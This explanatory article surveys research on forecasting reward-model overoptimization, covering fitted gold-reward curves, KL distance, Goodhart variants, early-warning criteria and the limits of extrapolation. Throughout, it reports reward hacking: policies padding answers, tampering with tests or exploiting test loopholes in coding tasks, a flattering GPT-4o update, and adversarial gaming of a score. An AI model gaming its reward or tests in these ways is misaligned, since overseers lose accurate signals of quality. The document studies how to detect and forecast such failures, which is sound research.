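# Forecasting reward-model overoptimization: whether fitted curves and disagreement between reward models give early warning

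## Reward models, proxies and what counts as an early warning

Reward-model overoptimization is a failure in training AI systems, especially language models. Because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer. They then train another model, the policy, to give answers that score well. In overoptimization, the score and the real quality of the answers rise together at first, but past some point the quality falls while the score keeps rising. The score is called the proxy reward, and the quality the developers want is called the true reward. Reward hacking is a broader term for behaviour that earns proxy reward in a way the designers would not endorse, such as padding an answer with empty sentences or tampering with the tests in a programming task.

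Overoptimization is easy to confuse with overfitting, but Lambert distinguishes them in *Lecture 9* of a course on language-model training. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy earns more reward even on new prompts, but that reward doesn't accurately measure the intended goal. Scoring responses to held-out prompts with the same reward model will therefore not reveal the problem.

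Developers want to predict the point at which quality will start to fall. Researchers have mainly tried fitting simple formulas to the rise and fall in quality, and watching for disagreement among several reward models.

### Training a reward model and optimizing against it

The raw material is a pile of comparisons: an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model is usually a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number, the score r. A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, turns two scores into a probability:

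P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A lead of one point means a 73% chance that the annotator prefers A, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the annotator's actual choice. Lambert points out in *Lecture 2* of the same course that only differences between scores matter, because adding a constant to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. Scores therefore have no natural zero. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) sets the zero at the average score of the initial policy, and most later research on the subject starts from this paper.

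The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm repeatedly updates the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. The usual objective is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy.

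### Measuring how much optimization has taken place

That penalty needs a measure of how far the optimized policy has strayed from the initial one, and the standard measure is the KL divergence. It is the average, over answers drawn from the optimized policy, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the optimized policy divided by its probability under the initial one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An unchanged policy has a KL divergence of zero. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the example of a policy that redraws until its answer falls in some chosen set, for which the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of that set's original probability. Restricting a policy to what used to be the top one per cent of its answers therefore gives a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

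Gao and colleagues plot their results against the optimization distance d, defined as the square root of the KL divergence, because KL behaves like a squared distance. For small changes, moving the policy twice as far quadruples the KL.

For best-of-n sampling nobody has to measure anything, since the KL divergence follows from n. Rank all possible answers by proxy score and write each rank as a fraction u between 0 and 1. A single draw from the initial policy is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale. The best of n draws lands at u with density n·u^(n−1), and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, log n + (n−1)·(average of log u). Under best-of-n the average of log u is −1/n, which gives

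KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000, the KL divergence is 6.91 − 0.999, or about 5.9 nats, and d is 2.43. For n = 60,000, it is 11.00 − 1.00, or about 10 nats, and d is 3.16. Sampling sixty times as much therefore increases d by less than a third, so best-of-n needs a lot of compute to move far from the initial policy. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

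The formula assumes that no single answer is likely enough to turn up twice among the n draws, an assumption that many papers left unstated. It is plausible for long passages of text but false for yes-or-no questions. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula gives an upper bound, not an exact value. Its counterexample is a policy with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. However large n becomes, best-of-n can at most give the better answer every time, which puts it only log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the starting policy, while the formula's value grows without limit.

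A more serious difficulty for forecasting is that the same KL distance can have different effects under different optimization methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to degrade it. A policy can drift in directions unrelated to reward, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal. Forecasters therefore can't predict the distance at which a proxy fails under reinforcement learning from the best-of-n distance alone.

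### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms by which this happens. Answer length can illustrate all four. Raters tend to favour longer answers, and reward models learn this preference. Policies then exploit it so often that *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), puts stylistic tricks, especially length, first among the forms of reward hacking.

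- Regressional: length is an imperfect sign of quality, so the longest answers include many that ran long by accident, and as a group they are less good than their length suggests.
- Extremal: longer answers were better across the range of lengths that the annotators saw, and stop being better far outside it.
- Causal: having a lot to say makes an answer both good and long, so adding words without adding information increases the length and does nothing for the quality.
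- Adversarial: a policy with an aim of its own works out that the score favours length, and pads its answers to serve that aim.

Some of these mechanisms make forecasting harder than others. Regressional error alone is benign. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy that equals the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy reward then adds a fixed fraction of a point of true reward, equal to the variance of the true reward divided by the sum of the two variances. If the variances are equal, half of every apparent gain is real. True reward rises more slowly than proxy reward but never falls, so a proxy with only this flaw has no peak to predict.

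Since true quality does fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments, there must be another cause, which they expect to be mostly the extremal kind of failure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents, notes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because they involve a sharp change in behaviour as optimization increases. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed, which follows one relationship with height below the top of the atmospheric boundary layer and another above it. Someone who extrapolated from perfect measurements of the lower region would still be wrong about the upper one. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to produce adversarial failures, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

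### Why experiments need a gold reward

A developer who could measure the true reward throughout training could stop when it started to fall, and would have little use for a forecast. But human judgements cost too much to collect throughout training, and it takes many of them to tell neighbouring stages apart because the stages differ only slightly in quality. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) study training in which a language model grades answers against a written rubric. They say that hacking in this setting often becomes visible only after training has already gone wrong.

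Overoptimization sometimes becomes visible only after release. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model endorse almost anything a user said, and withdrew it three days later. According to Lambert, a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had outweighed the other rewards in training. The update did well on offline benchmarks, and users in comparison tests preferred it. Expert testers said it felt off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for flattery.

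Gao and colleagues avoided the cost of human annotators by using a large reward model in their place. This gold reward model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimized policies against the proxies alone. They then scored the results with both the proxy and gold models. Running the gold model takes little compute, so they could measure the gold reward at as many distances as they liked.

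Other experiments build their gold reward differently. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, train policies to write programs. Their gold reward is a complete set of tests, and their proxy is an incomplete set with three known loopholes. Wang and colleagues, in the work on rubrics, use a language model's grade as the gold reward and create a flawed proxy by adding a bonus to that grade whenever an answer shows a chosen quirk, such as self-praise.

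All of these stand-ins are also proxies. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the setup doesn't measure the gap between what annotators mark as better and what people actually want. They also worry that reward models resemble one another. If the proxy and the gold model make the same mistake, it will look like a success in the experiment.

### What counts as an early warning

An early warning is a statement, made during optimization using only information available at the time, that a specified failure will happen later. The failure might be the peak, the distance d beyond which gold reward declines. In work on reward hacking, it is more often the onset, the first training step at which the measured rate of hacking passes a stated threshold. Papers use "predict" for several kinds of result, most of which don't meet this definition.

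The least demanding standard is fit, which means that a formula matches data the researchers have already collected. A curve with two adjustable coefficients can match many different hump-shaped patterns. A good fit shows that the decline is regular, but it gives no early warning, because the failure has already happened by the time there is a hump to fit.

Extrapolation is more demanding because the early part of a run has to determine the later part. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000 and only then sampled up to n = 60,000, so they fairly call this "a true advance prediction". But an extrapolation counts as a warning of the peak only if the early data end before the peak. The method also requires gold measurements from the same run, which a developer may not have in practice.

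Transfer means using measurements from one setup to predict the course of another that has a different reward model, dataset, training method or policy. Even imprecise transfer would be valuable, because small, cheap runs could then replace large, expensive ones. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) attempt this for programming tasks. They fit a simulator to a handful of small training runs and use it to predict when hacking will take over in runs they have not yet started.

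The hardest claim to establish is that a signal gives warning without any gold measurement. The best-known candidate is growing disagreement within an ensemble, a set of reward models that score the same answer. Beigi and colleagues propose another, which is to ask the policy during training whether a given program is correct and whether the tests would accept it anyway. A developer can watch such signals on a real run, but somebody has to decide how high the signal must go before it counts as an alarm. If the researchers chose that level after looking at the gold curves of the same runs, they have again shown only that the signal fits those runs.

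Forecasting a failure is also different from detecting one under way. With an early enough forecast, a developer can choose a different training run instead of stopping one after hacking has begun. Deng and colleagues make their forecast before the first step of training. The software agent that Wang and colleagues built to go with their rubric experiments searches training logs for the step at which hacking began, which is detection even when it is prompt. The distinction depends on the event being predicted. An alarm that sounds when 5% of answers are hacks has detected hacking, but it may still forecast when hacks will reach half of all answers, which is where Deng and colleagues place the onset.

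A warning can be judged by its lead time, its false alarms and its misses. Lead time is the number of training steps, or the amount of optimization, between the warning and the failure. A false alarm is a warning that no failure follows, and a miss is a failure that no warning preceded. Lead time is the most tempting to report, but it means little without the other two. The KL divergence rises steadily throughout reinforcement learning, so an alarm set at a low enough KL will go off well before every failure, but also in every healthy run. Only runs that stay healthy can reveal these false alarms, and experiments designed to produce hacking tend to have few. Wang and colleagues had two out of eight, in which the bonus was available but the policy never found it.

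Lowering the alarm threshold generally gives earlier warning but more false alarms. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of error is. A false alarm means abandoning a run that was still improving, while a missed warning can mean releasing a policy that is worse than an earlier version.

Lead time can also be measured only as precisely as the onset of failure is defined. Wang and colleagues located the onset in each run using twelve different pairs of thresholds. In one run, all twelve estimates fell between steps 478 and 492. In another, they ranged from step 301 to step 443, so a warning at step 290 would have come between 11 and 153 steps ahead, depending on the thresholds. Deng and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same training recipe reach onset at different steps, so they forecast a distribution of onset times instead of a single step. Checking such a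 forecast takes many runs.

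## The measured curves of true reward against optimization

Gao and colleagues measured in 2022 how gold reward changes with optimization distance, and most attempts to forecast overoptimization build on their curves. Two short formulas, one for each optimization method, fitted the results well.

### How Gao and colleagues measured the curves

The experiment used the same setting as InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model for following instructions, with prompts from a broad range of language tasks. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters and had already been trained to imitate human-written answers. It generated the 100,000 pairs of answers that the gold model labeled. The researchers always marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They held out 10% of the comparisons to test the proxies and trained them on the other 90,000. They left out two proxies with fewer than 3 million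 parameters because these did barely better than chance. They scaled the gold scores to a variance of one, so a gold reward of 1 is one standard deviation above the initial policy's average.

They used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for reinforcement learning, a standard algorithm that keeps each update to the policy small. They set the penalty for moving away from the initial policy to zero, except in one experiment on the penalty itself. Without this penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so the optimization distance d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

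To avoid drawing fresh answers for every value of n in best-of-n sampling, the researchers used a method OpenAI had already applied to WebGPT, a question-answering model. They draw one large pool of N answers to each prompt and sort it by proxy score. The answer in position i, counting from the worst, has the highest proxy score in a random subset of n answers with probability C(i−1, n−1)/C(N, n), where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y items from x. The average gold reward for that n is the sum of the answers' gold scores, each weighted by this probability. In a pool of four with n = 2, for example, the top answer has the highest score in three of the six possible pairs, the second in two, the third in one and the last in none.

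The pool of answers to each prompt still has to be as large as the largest n. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with openly available models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Generating and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU-hours and reached a KL divergence of only 8.4 nats.

In the published version of their paper, Gao and colleagues warn that a synthetic setup gives only a lower bound on overoptimization. They expect the underestimate to grow as the proxy approaches the gold model in size.

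### The two formulas

For best-of-n sampling, the gold reward R at distance d follows

R = d(a − b·d)

and for reinforcement learning it follows

R = d(a − b·log d)

The logarithm is natural, and each method has its own values of a and b. Both coefficients may depend on the proxy's size and the amount of its training data.

The expression in brackets is the average gold reward gained per unit of distance so far. Under best-of-n, it starts at a and drops by b with each further unit of d. Under reinforcement learning, it drops much more gradually, by b each time d grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). In both formulas, a larger a makes gold reward rise faster, and a larger b makes it start to decline sooner. For best-of-n, a is the initial slope of the curve, but for reinforcement learning it is the gold reward at d = 1, where log d is zero.

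The reinforcement-learning formula can't hold near the starting point. Its slope is a − b − b·log d, and log d goes to minus infinity as d goes to zero, so the formula implies that the first changes to the policy improve its answers at an unlimited rate. Gao and colleagues acknowledged this and tried alternatives with a finite slope at zero. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) made the extrapolations substantially worse. A power law, d(a − b·d^g), needed a third coefficient, g, and the best-fitting g was so small that the curve was nearly logarithmic anyway. They kept the logarithm, which describes the curve well only away from zero.

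### Why the gold reward rises with d and then turns

The researchers found both formulas by trying out different shapes on their data. Later theory explains the initial rise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, consider gold rewards that are normally distributed under the initial policy, with standard deviation σ. A general inequality for the KL divergence then limits the average gain of any other policy. For every positive number t,

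gain ≤ KL/t + t·σ²/2

The first term shrinks as t grows and the second term increases. Their sum is smallest at t = √(2·KL)/σ, which gives

gain ≤ σ·√(2·KL) ≈ 1.41·σ·d

No policy can exceed this ceiling, however good its reward model. A perfect proxy comes close to it. The best of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, and the ceiling at the corresponding distance is 3.44. So even a perfect proxy would produce a gold curve that rises roughly in a straight line against d, and an imperfect one starts with a shallower slope.

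The ceiling also shows roughly where the reinforcement-learning formula fails. With illustrative values of a = 1, b = 0.4 and σ = 1, the formula exceeds the ceiling at every distance below about 0.36.

Under best-of-n, the true reward can rise, fall and rise again. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, present a theorem that any bounded true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once, but this is too broad. Suppose the average true reward at proxy rank u, a fraction between 0 and 1, is u³ − u¹⁰⁰ + u⁵⁰⁰⁰. Best-of-n turns each term u^k into n/(n + k), so the true reward climbs to 0.71 at n = 18, falls to 0.24 near n = 700, and is back up to 0.92 by n = 60,000.

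Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a narrower result that avoids this problem. The best-of-n curve can't have more turning points than the curve of average true reward against proxy rank. An extra draw changes the selected answer only if it ranks above the current best. As n grows, the selected answer therefore moves towards the top of the ranking, and the best-of-n curve is a smoothed version of the curve of true reward against rank. If answers improve with rank up to some point and get worse above it, the best-of-n curve has a single peak. If they keep improving to the top, it never falls.

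Many reward models show no fall in true reward over the range researchers have tested. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, with 32 answers per prompt. Only one combination showed a statistically clear rise followed by a fall. In three others, choosing by proxy score reduced quality from the start. All four involved writing code. However, choosing among 32 answers corresponds to a KL divergence of only 2.5 nats, and true reward might fall in some of the other 61 combinations under stronger optimization.

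### Where the peak lies

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and has a height of a²/(4b). The gain falls back to zero when a − b·d = 0, at d = a/b, which is twice the distance of the peak and four times its KL divergence.

For reinforcement learning, the curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1. The bracket in the formula equals b there, so the peak's height is b times its distance. The gain returns to zero where log d = a/b. This is at e times the peak's distance and e², or about 7.4, times the peak's KL divergence.

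| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the peak | a/2b | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Height of the peak | a²/4b | b·e^(a/b − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain has gone | a/b | e^(a/b) |
| Illustrative coefficients | a = 1, b = 0.2 | a = 1, b = 0.4 |
| Peak in the example | d = 2.5 (6.25 nats) | d = 4.48 (20.1 nats) |
| Height in the example | 1.25 | 1.79 |
| Gain gone in the example | d = 5 (25 nats) | d = 12.2 (148 nats) |

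(One caption in the paper gives a/2b as the maximum gold score under best-of-n, but this is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

In the best-of-n example, true reward peaks at n of about 1,400. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion draws per prompt, which is too many to ever run, but a reinforcement-learning run can reach the corresponding point by continuing to train.

The peak's distance and height fully determine each curve. At x times the peak distance, the share of the maximum gain that remains is x(2 − x) for best-of-n and x(1 − log x) for reinforcement learning. Stopping halfway to the peak keeps 75% of the gain under best-of-n and 85% under reinforcement learning. Going twice as far as the peak keeps none of it under best-of-n and 61% under reinforcement learning. If these formulas hold, a developer who is unsure where the peak lies should stop too early rather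 than too late.

In these examples, the peak under reinforcement learning is also more sensitive to b than the best-of-n peak. Lowering b by an eighth, from 0.2 to 0.175, moves the best-of-n peak from 6.25 to 8.2 nats. The same proportional change under reinforcement learning, from 0.4 to 0.35, moves the peak from 20 to 41 nats, because that peak depends exponentially on a/b. A small error in b can therefore make a forecast of the reinforcement learning peak wrong by a factor of two in KL.

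### How the curve depends on the reward model

Gao and colleagues held the policy and the 90,000 training comparisons fixed and found that a and b changed smoothly with the proxy's size. Under best-of-n, both were roughly linear in the logarithm of the parameter count. Under reinforcement learning, a single value of a worked for every size, while b fell as the proxies grew. The formula therefore puts the peak at a larger KL divergence and a higher gold reward for a larger proxy. These trends let the researchers predict the peak gold reward for different proxy sizes. The size of the policy mattered much less, and a policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the one with 1.2 billion.

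More training data also helped, though a and b did not follow such clean trends. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. A proxy that assigns 50% to each answer has a loss of log 2, or 0.693, on held-out comparisons, and proxies trained on 2,000 comparisons averaged 0.686. Training on the same 2,000 four times lowered the loss only to 0.684, but training once on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655, so the proxies were limited by data rather than training steps. Larger proxies needed nearly as much data as small ones to pass this threshold. The researchers suspected that this might be peculiar to their setup, since it contradicted other results inside OpenAI.

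Coste and colleagues reproduced the general pattern with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. With clean labels, the fall in gold reward under best-of-n was hard to see, even at n = 12,500. They made it visible by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in 25% of the training comparisons, a rate they considered typical of disagreement between human annotators.

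Their results also suggest that a smooth trend across sizes can hide large differences between individual reward models. They trained five proxies of 44 million parameters on identical data, changing only the random seed, which set the starting values of the output layer and the order of the examples. Only some of the five overoptimized under best-of-n, and the one with the highest loss on held-out comparisons did not. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxies with equal held-out loss are equally robust to optimization, but most of their data points were averages over several seeds. A developer normally has one reward model, and its peak may be far from the average for its size.

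### The KL penalty acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested whether the usual KL penalty prevents overoptimization by varying its strength, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. Stronger penalties made the policy settle at a shorter distance. But at any given distance, the gold reward was the same as in a run with no penalty, so the penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping the run early. The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward.

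This would make forecasting easier, because one run without a penalty would trace the curve that every penalized run follows until it settles. The researchers cautioned that the result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. But according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a stronger penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance. If so, each penalty strength would need its own curve.

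When Coste and colleagues trained against a single reward model, a penalty prevented the fall in true reward only if it was strong enough to make the final policy significantly worse. This is consistent with the penalty acting like early stopping, since a penalty strong enough to prevent any fall may stop the policy well short of the peak.

Other constraints may work better than limiting the policy's distance from the initial policy. In experiments reported in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), the gold reward kept rising under a KL penalty only while the policy stayed close to the initial one. A method that kept the policy to the kinds of answers on which the reward model was reliable avoided overoptimization at larger distances. The distance at which the gold reward peaks therefore depends on both the proxy and the direction in which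 training moves the policy.

The curves measured without a KL penalty have become more relevant to current practice. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that recent large-scale training runs have succeeded with no explicit KL penalty. It adds that keeping a policy near its starting point does not correct the proxy reward, which remains just as wrong within the smaller region.

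### No good formula for the proxy score

Developers can always see the proxy reward, so a formula for its normal course would be useful, because a departure from that course might be a sign of trouble. Gao and colleagues tried to find such a formula and failed. Under best-of-n, the proxy reward plotted against d looks almost like a straight line, but it bends slightly, and a straight-line fit worked badly. The gold-reward formulas, with a much smaller b, gave predictions that were consistently too low at larger distances. Their best general description was that the proxy reward eventually grows roughly in proportion to d.

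The proxy reward keeps growing steadily after the gold reward starts to fall, so the proxy curve alone doesn't show where the gold reward peaks. The gold reward curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when plotted against proxy reward instead of distance. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to achieve the same gold reward, but it later reached a higher peak.

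### The smooth curve is an average over many prompts

Each point on the fitted curves is an average of the gold reward over many prompts. For a single prompt, the gold reward can change erratically as optimization increases. Gao and colleagues give an example in which a proxy reward model with 12 million parameters chose answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
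|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score never falls, because each larger sample contains the smaller ones. The gold score rises, falls and rises again. Stopping at the first decline would have kept the right answer, a sponge. But the gold model, evidently fallible too, gives its highest score to the pothole, so the best result by the experiment's own measure comes at n = 30,000.

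Some of this irregularity is due to chance, because the table follows a single series of draws. Averaging over many repeated series would give a smooth curve even for this one riddle. Differences between prompts would remain, and they limit what a developer can learn from a forecast of the average peak. Suppose half of all prompts follow the best-of-n formula with a = 1 and b = 0.4, and the other half with a = 1 and b = 0.1. The average follows the same formula with b = 0.25 and peaks at d = 2. By then the first group, which peaked at d = 1.25, has lost over a third of its best gain, while the second group keeps improving until d = 5.

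If the curves for separate groups have other shapes, their average may not have just one peak. Gui and colleagues note that a mixture of easy prompts that peak early and hard prompts that peak late can produce several turning points, and they recommend examining such groups separately.

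## Forecasting the peak from measurements taken before it

A developer who knows a and b can calculate the peak. To get an early warning, the developer has to estimate them while gold reward is still rising, and the forecast will be right only if four things are true:

- The developer can measure gold reward during the run.
- The formula holds beyond the range of the early data.
- The early measurements determine a and b precisely enough before the peak arrives.
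- No new kind of failure sets in later.

### The advance test of the formulas

The best evidence that the formula holds beyond the early data is Gao and colleagues' test of it on best-of-n sampling. After choosing the formula, they extended their measurements from n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They fitted a and b to the data below 6 nats and plotted the curves against the later measurements. They judged the predictions accurate but gave no numerical error for them.

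The test could confirm a forecast of the peak only if a proxy's gold reward peaked after the data used for the fit ended and before the last measurement. Those points were at KL divergences of 6 and 10 nats, or distances of 2.45 and 3.16. The formula puts the peak at a/(2b), so a/b had to be between 4.9 and 6.3. If a/b was lower, gold reward had already peaked within the fitted data, and the test could check only the rest of a decline. If it was higher, the peak lay beyond the last measurement, and the test could check only a further rise. Gao and colleagues don't list the peaks, so their test supports the formula but doesn't show that it ever forecast a peak that then occurred. Because b falls as proxies grow, the smallest proxies are the most likely to have peaked before 6 nats.

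They also extrapolated the reinforcement-learning formula from the early part of each run, but this was a weaker test because they had chosen the formula after seeing the complete curves. They had rejected a rival partly because it extrapolated worse, so the formula they kept would naturally look good on these runs. They marked the end of the early data on a plot without giving its value in nats, so here too the paper doesn't establish whether it came before the peak.

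### How errors in the coefficients move the peak

Under best-of-n, the KL divergence at the peak is (a/2b)², so an estimate of a/b that is 10% too high makes the forecast KL 21% too high (1.1² = 1.21). The error in the number of draws, n, is much larger because n grows exponentially with KL. If the true peak is at 6.25 nats, the forecast would be 7.56 nats, or about 5,200 draws per prompt instead of 1,400.

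Under reinforcement learning, the KL divergence at the peak is e^(2(a/b − 1)). If the true a/b is 3, the peak is at e⁴, or about 55 nats, but an estimate of 3.3 would put it at about 99 nats and an estimate of 2.7 at about 30. An error of δ in a/b multiplies the forecast by e^(2δ), so the same percentage error in a/b changes the forecast by a larger factor when the peak is at a higher KL divergence.

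Acting on a slightly wrong forecast loses much less gold reward than these figures suggest, because the curves are nearly flat around the peak. A best-of-n developer who goes 10% too far in distance loses 1% of the maximum gain. In the reinforcement-learning example, stopping at 99 nats instead of 55 loses about 5.5%. Larger errors lose far more, with a 30% overestimate of a/b losing 75% of the gain and a 30% underestimate losing 23%. A forecast can therefore be poor at predicting when gold reward will start to fall and still be a reasonable guide to when to stop.

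Small errors in measured gold reward can produce a large error in the forecast peak. Dividing the best-of-n formula by d gives the straight line a − b·d, so measurements at two values of n are enough to estimate a and b. Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.2, which puts the peak at n of about 1,400. The developer measures gold reward at n = 4 and n = 16, each with an independent standard error of 0.02 standard deviations, which takes roughly 2,500 scored answers per measurement. The estimate of a/b is then 5 with a standard error of about 1, and one standard error either way puts the forecast peak between about 150 and 22,000 draws. Measuring at n = 32 and n = 1,000 instead narrows that range to between 760 and 2,700 draws, but by then the developer has almost reached the peak.

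### Formulas that agree early and disagree about the peak

These calculations assume that the developer has the right formula. With only early measurements, the developer may be unable to distinguish it from alternatives such as d(a − b·log(1 + d)) and the power law d(a − b·d^g), both of which Gao and colleagues rejected for reinforcement learning.

Suppose a run's gold reward follows d(a − b·log d) with a = 1 and b = 0.4, and the developer measures it without error at d = 1 and d = 2. Every formula in this table passes exactly through both points.

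| Formula | Gold reward at d = 1.5 | Forecast peak |
|---|---|---|
| d(a − b·log d), the true curve | 1.257 | 20.1 nats |
| Power law with g = 0.1 | 1.260 | 14.9 nats |
| d(a − b·log(1 + d)) | 1.271 | 9.4 nats |
| Power law with g = 0.5 | 1.274 | 7.6 nats |
| d(a − b·d), the best-of-n formula | 1.292 | 5.3 nats |

Halfway between the two measurements, the curves differ by less than 0.04 standard deviations, yet their peaks differ by a factor of almost four in KL. The measurements determine how much the average gain per unit of distance drops between d = 1 and d = 2, but the peak depends on how fast that average keeps dropping beyond d = 2. In the best-of-n formula, it drops by the same amount for every further unit of distance, while in the logarithmic formula it drops by that amount each time the distance doubles.

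Gao and colleagues could rank the formulas because they had measured the later part of the curves. A developer at d = 2 doesn't have that data and has to take the formula from earlier runs, assuming the new run resembles them.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) relates a policy's peak gold rating to the sizes of the policy and the reward model, using 16 configurations and six fitted coefficients. It calls these fits descriptive and warns that a good fit to its own data does not establish a universal law. The paper also does not use its exploratory KL curves as evidence, because the processing behind their horizontal axis could not be fully reconstructed.

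### Extrapolating from small samples

Some forecasts from small samples have nevertheless been accurate. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) predicts how often a verifier (a test or model that checks answers) will select a correct answer as n grows. With a simulated verifier on mathematics and programming problems, the method used a pilot of 32 samples to predict accuracy up to n = 8,192, with an average error of 1.9 percentage points, compared with 7.6 for a power law. With real tests on programming problems, its average error was 2.1 points, compared with 2.8 for the power law.

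The method did worse in the case most like best-of-n with a learned reward model, where a language model scored attempted fixes to real software bugs and the highest-scoring attempt was selected. Its average error was 3.3 points, against 1.6 for the power law, although the forecasts extended only to n = 16.

*Test-Time Personalization* (2026) predicts a whole best-of-n curve from a few properties of the reward model, chiefly how well its scores correlate with quality on a validation set. Across 15 pairs of task and reward model, the predictions were off by 2.9% on average. But they stopped at n = 30, a KL divergence of only 2.4 nats. The developer also has to calibrate the scale first, using a curve from selecting responses with the true quality measure.

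Both papers report forecast errors in the height of the curve. Because the curve is flat around its peak, a forecast can be within one or two percentage points of the right height everywhere and still put the peak in the wrong place.

Forecasting the proxy reward requires no gold data. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) assumes that the highest proxy scores follow the upper part of a normal distribution, fits that distribution to a small sample, and predicts the best score in a much larger one. This helps in deciding how much computation to use if the reward model is trustworthy, but it does not indicate where the gold reward will peak.

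### The cost and noise of human labels

Gold reward is much harder to measure with human annotators than with a gold reward model, because annotators usually provide comparisons and the differences that matter near the peak are tiny. In the best-of-n example with a = 1 and b = 0.2, going 10% beyond the peak lowers gold reward by 0.0125 standard deviations. If answers' gold scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, and annotators always choose the better answer, they will prefer the answers from the peak about 50.35% of the time. With about 20,000 comparisons, the excess over 50% would equal one standard error.

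Real annotators don't always choose the better answer. Aouad and colleagues simulated this by drawing each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability. In their set of 300,000 comparisons, 33.6% of the labels contradicted the gold model's ranking. A developer can reduce the cost of annotation by using a language model as the judge, or a test suite where the task allows it, but the forecast is then for the peak in the judge's or test suite's scores.

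### Failures that the early data cannot contain

Even perfect measurements and the right formula for the early data may not be enough to forecast the peak. Gui and colleagues prove that a defect confined to a small top fraction δ of the proxy ranking has almost no effect on best-of-n until n approaches 1/δ. Suppose two reward models rank answers equally well except in the top ten-thousandth. The average gold rewards of the answers they select can differ by at most 1% of the range of possible rewards at n = 100, but by up to 63% at n = 10,000.

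No measurement at n = 100 is therefore likely to distinguish a reward model that keeps improving from one that is about to fail. Gui and colleagues conclude that no finite pool of answers can certify that gold reward will keep rising beyond the size of the pool, and they advise developers never to extrapolate a rising curve past that size. A developer who does so is relying on an assumption about answers that nobody has sampled, although the result doesn't show that such hidden defects are common.

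### Why not simply stop when gold reward falls?

If a forecast requires gold measurements during the run, a developer could skip the forecast and stop training once those measurements start to fall. *EvalStop* (2026), which compares stopping rules for a platform that runs many training jobs, provides good evidence that this works. A rule based on an evaluation of real performance raised an alarm in only 1.5% of healthy runs, and 98.3% of its alarms were correct. It also cut wasted computation by 21.8% compared with a similar scheduler that never stopped jobs early.

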